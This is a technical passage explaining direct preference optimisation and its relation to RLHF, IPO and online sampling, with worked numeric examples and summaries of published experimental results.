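The formula now predicts votes from two policies, with no reward in it. DPO puts the policy being trained, $\pi$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and looks for the $\pi$ that makes the recorded votes most probable. It therefore minimises

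$$-\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Computing it takes only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the two responses.

In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ has log-ratios of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 for A, B and C. Adjacent log-ratios differ by 1, so the policy predicts that B beats A 73% of the time and C beats A 88% of the time, matching the raters' votes. At $\beta = 0.5$, adjacent log-ratios must differ by 2 to predict the same votes, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. These again match the RLHF optimum.

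Each training step on a pair raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's, weighted by the probability that the current policy assigns to the loser winning the vote. This weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and shrinks as the policy learns to predict the vote.

### The policy as an estimate of the reward

Researchers call $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ the policy's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing rewards this way doesn't restrict which preferences the reward can express, as long as any policy is allowed. Every reward function differs from exactly one implicit reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and that amount can't be inferred from votes.

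DPO counts as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because the policy it trains is also an estimate of the reward. DPO searches over policies, each already optimal for its own implicit reward, so it avoids the reinforcement learning problem that maximum-entropy IRL has to solve for every candidate reward.

A policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward, even if it is badly trained, because this is an algebraic identity. How closely that reward matches what people want depends on the preference comparisons and on how well the policy fits them.

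### Logits as a Q-function

The derivation treats a whole response as one action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues repeated it for single tokens. They used the Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, here with the KL penalties included. The value of a state is $V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$, a smoothed maximum over the available actions. The optimal policy is then

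$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}$$

A language model already computes its next-token probabilities this way. It gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. So $\beta$ times the logits is the optimal Q-function for some reward, though that reward may be strange.

The implicit reward of a single token works out as

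$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding the token. This is the true reward shaped with the potential $V^*$. Over a whole response the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt, and the value of the prompt is $\beta \log Z(x)$. The token-level derivation therefore arrives at the same loss.

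The earlier responses P, which reasons first, and Q, which answers immediately, have total rewards of 2 and 1. Suppose the reference policy starts each of them half the time and then has only one way to continue. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy chooses P with probability 0.73. The implicit reward is 0.38 for P's opening, −0.62 for Q's opening and zero for everything after that, because the policy has a choice only at the opening. These values are the same whether raters liked P for its reasoning or for its answer. Token-level implicit rewards therefore indicate which choices lead to a better response, and those choices may not be the words that raters liked.

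Rafailov and colleagues looked at these token rewards in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards changed mainly at the altered words. This example is encouraging, but it does not show how often the model assigns credit correctly.

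They also searched for high-probability responses, which in theory is the same as searching for a high reward minus the KL penalty. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of only the most probable one, raised win rates by 10–15%. Wider searches produced very long summaries and lower win rates. Like any other reward model, an implicit reward evidently has errors that a strong enough search will find.

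### When do RLHF and DPO give the same policy?

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that two-stage RLHF and DPO have the same solution under three conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to express the same set of reward functions. The developer must optimise every stage exactly. And the best-fitting policy out of all conceivable policies must be one that the model can represent, a condition known as realisability. (Without a reference policy, the first two conditions are enough.)

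The core of the argument is short. Suppose the fitted reward is $\beta \log(\hat\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\hat\pi$ is DPO's solution. Put it into the RLHF objective, and the reference policy cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

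The right side is largest when $\pi = \hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning only recovers the policy that DPO would have fitted directly.

The theorem holds even with little data or poor coverage. If a single lucky vote makes a bad response look best, both methods will return the same bad policy. The theorem also holds when people don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, since it compares two ways of fitting that model to the same votes.

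In practice the two methods often perform differently, including in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, so at least one condition must fail. Matching classes are a fairly plausible assumption, because developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy. But a reward model outputs one number for a finished response, while an implicit reward is a sum of token log-ratios, and one may be harder to fit than the other.

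### When the policy cannot express the optimum

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses the case where no policy the model can represent has the true reward as its implicit reward. Even with unlimited votes, DPO then selects the implicit reward whose predicted vote probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by an average of KL divergences weighted by how often raters compared each pair. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developer collected.

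The counterexample has three responses with the same reward gaps as A, B and C, and a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third. The model has a single adjustable number, $\theta$, and produces A, B and C in proportion to 1, $e^\theta$ and $e^{-\theta}$. It can't make both B and C more likely than A, although people prefer both to A.

If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, DPO matches the 73% of votes for B by setting $\theta = 1/\beta$. This raises the probability of B and lowers that of C, the best response. Gopalan and colleagues' proof covers large values of $\beta$, but we can calculate the results directly for $\beta = 1$:

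| Policy | θ | A | B | C | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all votes on A and B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DPO, nearly all votes on B and C | −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, nearly all votes on A and C | −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

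In the second row, training made the policy worse, even with unlimited votes that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. RLHF with an accurate reward model can't make the policy worse than the reference policy at its optimum. Keeping the reference policy incurs no penalty, so the optimal policy's average reward must be at least as high.

The example depends on a lopsided dataset. With equal numbers of votes on the three pairs, DPO sets $\theta$ to about −0.43, which is in the right direction. The model is also far more rigid than any real network. The example shows that DPO has no general guarantee, but we can't infer from it how often real training goes in the wrong direction.

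Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in the reward that would not alter the RLHF policy, at least for small movements away from the reference policy. In the example, the numbers for B and C can take any value as long as they are equal. Adding 1.5 to both lets the model fit all three pairs exactly with $\theta = -0.5$, whichever pair has the most votes. For large $\beta$, the corresponding value, $-0.5/\beta$, matches the RLHF optimum. At $\beta = 1$ it does not reach −1, but the loss is small.

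Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gap was smaller when the training pairs were made from MMLU-Pro's own questions, with DPO reaching 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These gains are large for a small change to the loss, but they don't establish that misspecification was the cause, because the extra numbers in AuxDPO could also help by absorbing votes that are noisy or hard to fit.

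### Which method wins?

RLHF has an advantage in the counterexample because its reward model can express the true reward. Shi, Song and colleagues also considered reward models that can't express it (*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, 2025). They assumed unlimited data and exact optimisation, and judged each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
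|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can win; equal if the two classes match |

DPO does better in the top right because a poor reward model discards information that a flexible policy could have learned from the votes. For the table entries marked "at least as good", Shi and colleagues give problems in which one method is strictly better. Collecting new labels on the policy's own responses doesn't always remove DPO's disadvantage in the bottom left, even with a sampling scheme designed for this.

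They expect a policy to reach the limits of its capacity sooner than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy has to encode the Q-function, so its probability for the first token must already reflect how good every continuation is and how likely the reference policy is to produce it. This favours RLHF, but the reward model isn't always as large as the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion.

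Shi and colleagues tested the table on GPT-2 Large, with an existing harmlessness model standing in for people's true reward. When RLHF used that model as its reward model and half the policy's layers were frozen, it beat a version of DPO that collects new labels. DPO won when the whole policy could be trained but only the last layers of the reward model could change. The experiments are small and impose the limits artificially, so they confirm the logic but don't show which cell of the table applies to a real project.

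The two methods can also need different amounts of data when neither model is limited. Shi and colleagues analysed two-token responses whose reward depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features of the first token. A reward model that uses this sparsity has a squared error of order $k \log d / n$ after $n$ comparisons, while DPO's is of order $d/n$. DPO can't use the sparsity because its policy must account for the value of the second token when choosing the first, and that value can depend on all the features.

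They cite measurements in which $k$ was 4.2% to 7.5% of $d$. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, and ignoring constants, DPO would then need a modest 1.6 to 2.9 times as many comparisons, approximately. The better rate also requires searching over sets of features, which is slow when there are many. A faster method has a weaker bound, which is no better than DPO's at the sample sizes where they prove DPO must do badly.

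### Unanimous votes and IPO

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, raised a different objection, which applies even to a perfectly flexible policy. If one response wins every recorded comparison with another, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when the gap between their rewards is infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty has no effect.

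Unanimous votes are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer one response, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time. Many datasets have only one vote per pair, so the vote on every pair is unanimous.

DPO's loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. At $\beta = 0.1$, predicting the vote with 99% confidence requires a gap of 46, which means multiplying the winner's odds against the loser by about $10^{20}$. A separate reward model's loss also has no finite optimum, but Azar and colleagues point out that developers regularise the model, so its rewards stay finite in practice. DPO loses this regularisation when it removes the reward model. Developers can stop DPO training early, but then the result depends on when they stop as well as on $\beta$.

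Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which RLHF and DPO measure preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both maximise the average log-odds of winning. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning itself:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

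where $\mu$ is the distribution of the responses in the data. This is RLHF with a response's average win rate as its reward. Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$.

As with DPO, rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives a loss that needs no reward model:

$$\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

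The loss moves the gap between log-ratios towards a fixed target, so the gap doesn't grow without limit. At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, so the winner's odds rise by a factor of about 150 before training stops widening the gap. If the votes on a pair are split, the winning and losing terms move the gap in opposite directions, and it settles at a smaller value.

IPO and DPO can give very similar results when votes are far from unanimous. If $\mu$ is the reference policy, the responses A, B and C have average win rates of 0.35, 0.57 and 0.76. IPO at $\beta = 0.2$ gives them probabilities of 0.17, 0.30 and 0.52, almost the same as DPO gives at $\beta = 1$. The same $\beta$ therefore doesn't mean the same strength of penalty in the two methods.

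IPO's optimal policy depends on how the developer sampled the responses that raters compared, because a win rate depends on the responses it is measured against. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives this dependence. DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the sampling if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy is flexible enough. IPO's fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair and still leave the loser more probable. At $\beta = 0.1$, this happens when the reference policy was over 150 times as likely to produce the loser as the winner.

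Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small bandit problems. Gopalan and colleagues compared it with DPO on MMLU-Pro. After training on UltraFeedback, IPO scored 31.7% and DPO scored 27.1%. After training on questions like those in MMLU-Pro, the two methods scored about the same.

### Why preferred responses can become less likely

Both losses depend only on the gap between the two log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that neither loss keeps each response's probability near its reference value. Either loss can therefore fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, provided the other response's probability falls by a larger factor.

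Some of this is what we should want. Raters prefer B to A, yet the optimal policy lowers B from 0.30 to 0.29 because C is better still. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive a more general reason from the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The right side is negative once the policy has moved, so the implicit reward of the reference policy's typical responses has to fall on average, by 0.33 in the example. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, which makes those responses typical of it, so their probabilities should fall too. In the summarisation experiment, the implicit rewards of preferred responses declined after such fine-tuning but stayed above zero without it.

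The identity doesn't determine which responses gain the lost probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the drop "likelihood displacement". They class it as benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and as catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. They found both kinds after training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but most of the notable gains went to variants such as "yes". When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely.

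One proposed explanation for why training can make the preferred response less likely is that similar responses share parameters. A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying its internal state by that token's vector. A training step moves the state in the direction of the winner's vector minus the loser's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and the vectors have only one component, which measures how affirmative a word is, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. The winner minus the loser is then $-1 - (-2) = 1$, so a step of size 1 adds 1 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 1 from that of "No" and subtracts 2 from that of "Never". "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises relative to both, so "No" can become less likely overall. If every response had its own parameter, a step on one pair would always make the winner more likely.

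The same displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Replacing DPO with IPO didn't prevent displacement in the one-word experiments. In the refusal experiment, removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations worked, and was more effective than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to raise the probability of the preferred response directly.

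## Why does sampling from the current policy help when the labels stay fixed?

PPO trains on responses from the current policy and DPO doesn't, but both learn about people's preferences from the same fixed labels.

In principle, sampling shouldn't help, because scoring new responses adds no human preference labels. Swamy and colleagues make this point with the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data can't add information about its source. In theory, someone with the reward model could even calculate the optimal policy without drawing any samples. Yet methods that score new samples usually outperform DPO trained on the same labels.

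The inequality limits how much a perfect learner could learn from the labels. Real training falls short of that limit, so one method can beat another by learning more from the same labels. Researchers disagree about where DPO falls short.

### Responses missing from the data

One explanation is that DPO has no control over responses outside its dataset. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu et al., 2024) gives an example with three responses, where the reference policy never produces the third and raters always prefer the first to the second. DPO's loss depends only on the odds between the first two, so a policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 fits as well as one that gives them 1, 0 and 0, even though it returns a response nobody has judged 90% of the time. PPO can't learn a policy that produces the third response, because the KL penalty for producing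 a response with a reference probability of zero is infinite.

This example relies on unanimous votes and on an implicit reward that can be wrong by any amount. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO can fail even without either. They assumed that DPO's implicit reward is nearly correct for every response the reference policy gives, including the per-prompt constant, which votes can't determine.

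Suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. Suppose also that B's reward is 1 higher than A's and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.27, 0.73 and 0. If the implicit rewards of A and B both fall by 0.1, the gap between them stays the same, so the policy still predicts every vote correctly. But the probabilities of A and B now add up to $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$, and the other 9.5% goes to C. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same error would give C 63%. In both cases the KL divergence is infinite, so the policy's reward minus its penalty is minus infinity.

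The infinite loss overstates how bad the policy would be in practice, because it comes entirely from the KL term and real language models give almost no response a probability of exactly zero. If the reference policy gave C a probability of $10^{-20}$, C would add only about 4 to the KL divergence at $\beta = 1$. The loss in actual reward is at most 9.5% of the range of possible rewards. The proof shows that such a policy satisfies the accuracy condition, but not that training would find it. However, the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues suggests that training can find something similar.

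Song and colleagues generalise the example to a separation between the two kinds of method. They measure coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over all prompts and responses. Global coverage means that some number $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ bounds this ratio for every policy. DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. When global coverage holds and the implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, DPO falls short of the optimal policy by at most a constant times $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

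RLHF needs coverage only of policies near the reference policy, because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. The argument is short. Suppose every fitted reward lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy $\hat\pi$ must do at least as well on the RLHF objective as the unchanged reference policy, which has no penalty, so

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r] \;\le\; 2R'$$

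The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore at most $2R'/\beta$. RLHF's loss has the same form as DPO's, except that $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is replaced by the largest ratio among policies within that limit.

For text, the two constants differ enormously. With $10^{500}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, the rarest has a reference probability of at most $10^{-500}$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{500}$. The constant for RLHF is smaller but still large. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. Huang and colleagues argued that a KL penalty is too weak for RLHF to succeed when the data cover only one good policy, and Song and colleagues suspect the same.

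The separation also depends on the limit $R'$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would apply to RLHF too if the reward model could give C an unlimited score. Developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores, but DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. The result is consistent with the theorem that RLHF and DPO have the same solution, because that theorem requires both to be able to express the same rewards, and a bounded reward model breaks this condition.

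DPO can generalise correctly to a response that is missing from the data. Song and colleagues describe three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), each equally likely under the reference policy. Suppose raters compare only the first two, and the second has a reward 1 higher. If the log-ratios are a weighted sum of the features, DPO at $\beta = 1$ gives the three responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both compared responses become less likely, and the third, which no rater saw, becomes twice as likely. This is the right outcome if the true reward is also a weighted sum of these features.

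### Fresh samples without scores

Song and colleagues used their analysis to design hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which minimises

$$\text{DPO loss} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

HyPO computes its DPO loss on the fixed comparisons and its KL term on responses sampled from the current policy. Nobody labels or scores the sampled responses, so HyPO tests whether fresh samples help when they are used only to keep the policy near the reference policy.

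They trained Pythia models to summarise posts from Reddit, using the TL;DR dataset, with GPT-4 as judge and three runs of each method.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 points for the smaller model, so its improvement is less certain than the larger model's. HyPO also did better than DPO at training the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, however, HyPO only kept the score close to the original model's, at 8.09 compared with 8.10, while DPO lowered it to 7.75.

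These results support the coverage explanation, although some of the gain may come from a stronger penalty overall. Song and colleagues note that HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on the summarisation task. Keeping the policy close to the reference policy therefore accounts for part of the advantage of sampling from the current policy, but apparently not all of it.

### What the early comparisons tested

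Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two approaches on four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from the Chat Arena website. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model, treated its choices as the truth and used it to relabel the data. They then trained 770-million-parameter policies in two ways, both with the IPO loss:

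- **Fixed pairs.** The policy trained directly on the relabelled comparisons.
- **Current-policy pairs.** A 770-million-parameter preference model learned from the same comparisons, then labelled pairs of responses that the policy had just generated.

With both fixed pairs and current-policy pairs, performance rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. At the same KL divergence, policies trained on current-policy pairs generally did better, and their best performance was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the fixed pairs but only one for the current-policy pairs, so uneven tuning doesn't explain the result.

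Their most informative experiment tested whether the fresh pairs helped because they covered a wider range of responses. They saved every labelled pair from a current-policy run and trained a new policy on the saved pairs. Training on them in the original order reproduces the run. Random order keeps the same pairs and labels, but the policy no longer trains on responses like those it currently produces. Shuffling removed most of the advantage, except on Chat Arena, where the shuffled pairs came close to matching the original run. A small amount of shuffling did not hurt performance.

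The shuffled pairs covered the same responses as the successful run, so wider coverage can't be the whole explanation. Their labels also came from the same preference model, so having a separate preference model isn't sufficient either. However, IPO's optimal policy depends on which responses it compares, so the fresh and shuffled versions have different targets. Some of the difference between them might therefore remain even with perfect optimisation.

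Better responses in the fixed dataset didn't help much. Tang and colleagues generated pairs with a policy that had already finished current-policy training, and labelled them with the 11-billion-parameter model. A new policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point. A likely reason is that every comparison was between two strong responses. The new policy could learn which of the two was better, but not how either compared with the weak responses it produced at the start of training. Pairs that resembled the starting policy's own output worked better.

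They also measured how accurately each policy's implicit reward predicted the winning response in the fixed pairs. Policies trained on those pairs reached 60% to 70%, while policies trained on current-policy pairs scored slightly below 50% but wrote better responses. Being able to rank responses from another source evidently doesn't make a policy likely to produce good ones, so this accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between policies.

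To study when fresh samples matter, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, first used an artificial problem in which each response is ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and the training algorithm has access to the true reward. With the same total number of samples, drawing small batches from recent policies worked better than drawing large batches less often. The advantage was substantial when the reference policy rarely gave the best responses and much smaller when it often did.

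Fresh samples helped the algorithm search for good responses. They couldn't have helped by revealing preferences, since the algorithm had access to the reward. Suppose each word of a ten-word response can be good or bad, and the reference policy picks a good one 10% of the time. It will produce ten good words about once in ten billion samples. But the best of 25 samples typically has three good words. If training on that sample raises the rate to 30%, the best of the next 25 typically has six. Two more rounds raise this to nine and then ten. The search then takes 100 samples instead of about ten billion, provided that the scores are right and what the policy learns generalizes to every position.

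Tajwar and colleagues found the same pattern when PPO used a learned reward model. Fresher batches produced shorter responses when the aim was very short ones, which the reference policy rarely gave, but the age of the batches hardly mattered when the aim was about the average length in the data (203). Fresher samples also helped a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of instructions with simulated preferences. All these runs sampled from the policy, so they measure the effect of fresher samples, not the difference between PPO and DPO.

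### One optimiser, one set of labels

Comparing PPO with DPO changes the training algorithm as well as the source of the responses. Swamy and colleagues avoided this by using DPO's loss throughout. They worked with Pythia models on the TL;DR summarisation task, as follows:

1. Take a model after supervised fine-tuning and train it with DPO on the human comparisons.
2. Train a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model with one linear layer added.
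3. Sample 25 summaries for each prompt in the comparisons, either from the fine-tuned model or from the DPO policy.
4. Rank the samples with the reward model, pair the best with the worst, and train the policy that wrote them on those pairs. The loss and all the settings are the same as in step 1.

Here, sampling happens once per round and not at every training step. GPT-4o judged the results over three runs.

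With the same number of training steps, the new pairs worked better than the human comparisons. When the samples came from the fine-tuned model, the win rate was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether training used all the comparisons or only a fraction. A round that started from the DPO policy improved that policy more than a second pass over the human comparisons did. That round also improved the likelihood of the data combined with a KL penalty, which doesn't depend on a judge, so the gain wasn't merely a quirk of GPT-4o's judgments.

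Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations.

| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods that sample can keep the policy near the reference policy | Use the same regularisation with both kinds of pair | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier, even if they are redundant | Add prompts from the fine-tuning data, nearly tripling the number of new pairs | Almost no change |
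| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only comparisons between the fine-tuned model's summaries, labelled by GPT-4o | A round from the DPO policy still improved it |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | Use reward models and implicit rewards to pick the best of many samples | Reward models did better, but they were also better on familiar responses |

These tests weaken the explanations but don't rule them out. For example, adding prompts isn't the same as drawing fresher samples for each prompt, so the second test doesn't rule out the kind of search that Tajwar and colleagues studied.

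In the third test, when the original comparisons were also between the fine-tuned model's summaries, a round of new pairs from that model only matched DPO instead of beating it as usual. In the main experiment, the human comparisons involved summaries from many different policies. Some of the 10 to 12 point gap may therefore reflect how closely the training responses resembled the policy's own, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding about which fixed pairs work best.

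Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, blame the loss function instead. They prove that losses like those of DPO and IPO can't improve a policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference policy is already perfect. This tradeoff may well make DPO worse in practice, but it doesn't explain a gap between two policies both trained with DPO's loss.

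### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues propose that the gap arises because a good reward function is often simpler than the policy that maximises it. They call this difference a generation–verification gap. In a maze, for example, the reward function only has to rank reaching the exit without walking through a wall above everything else, while the policy has to specify which way to turn at every junction.

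We can view both RLHF and DPO as searches for the policy that best explains the votes. DPO searches all the policies that the network can represent. RLHF first finds a fairly simple reward that explains the votes, then looks for the optimal policy for that reward, so in effect it searches only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two methods would agree if DPO searched only those policies, provided that the network can represent the optimal policy for the chosen reward. Nobody knows a practical way to impose that restriction except by training a reward model first.

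The reward model can help without new labels because it adds the assumption that people's preferences follow a simple rule. When that assumption is correct, it can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Shi and colleagues prove such a reduction in their result on sparse rewards, described in the previous section.

Reward models usually have about as many parameters as policies, so the hypothesis also requires that large networks need less data to learn simple functions than complicated ones. Much evidence from other areas of deep learning supports this, though researchers disagree about the reason. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. We would expect this if judging summaries is fairly simple.

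If the hypothesis is right, the gap should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Two experiments tested this. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries and GPT-4o supplied the preferences. A round of new pairs then improved the DPO policy by only about 1 percentage point. The second experiment replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference summary. Calculating this score requires the reference summary, and anyone who has that could simply copy it. The new pairs gave no improvement, but a second pass over the original pairs raised the score slightly, so the policy hadn't already reached its limit.

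Both predictions were correct, but other explanations predict the same results. Coverage problems also shrink when responses are short. The coverage coefficient in the earlier example was about 5,500 for 100 tokens, but it would be only 1.3 for three tokens. Good responses are also easier to find when there are only two words to choose. For ROUGE-L, a reward model without the reference summaries will probably predict the score inaccurately, and no explanation implies that a policy should benefit from inaccurate scores.

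If the hypothesis is right, the gap should also vanish with unlimited comparisons, since enough of them would determine the policy directly. The gap did not clearly shrink over the dataset sizes that Swamy and colleagues tried. They conclude that summarisation would need far more data than is available. That may be true, but it leaves the prediction untested. Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment is another difficulty for the hypothesis. The preference model labelled their shuffled pairs, so the policy had access to whatever simple rule that model had learned, and it still did worse.

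Swamy and colleagues' experiments give good evidence that the gap exists when the optimiser and labels are the same. But they all use one task and one family of small models, so they don't establish how large the gap is for current models, or whether it grows on longer tasks, as the hypothesis implies.

### A reward model without fresh samples

HyPO draws fresh samples but has no reward model. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, instead fit a reward model to the fixed comparisons and use it to improve the labels on those same comparisons. Their method, DP3O, never samples responses from the policy during training.

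In ordinary DPO, the label on each pair records only which response won. DP3O replaces it with a weighted average of that vote and the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response wins. In the first section's example, about one rater in eight votes for A over C. For that vote, DPO would use a target of 1 for A. A reward model fitted to all the votes would put A's chance at 0.12, so with equal weights DP3O's target would be 0.56. The policy then learns much less from the unusual vote.

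Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. A larger reward model was used to generate the preferences and evaluate the results. They ran iterative DPO for three rounds, each time sampling new responses and labelling them with a reward model fitted to the original comparisons. They repeated the experiment with some of the labels randomly reversed.

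| Method | Average win rate | With 30% of labels reversed | With 45% reversed | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
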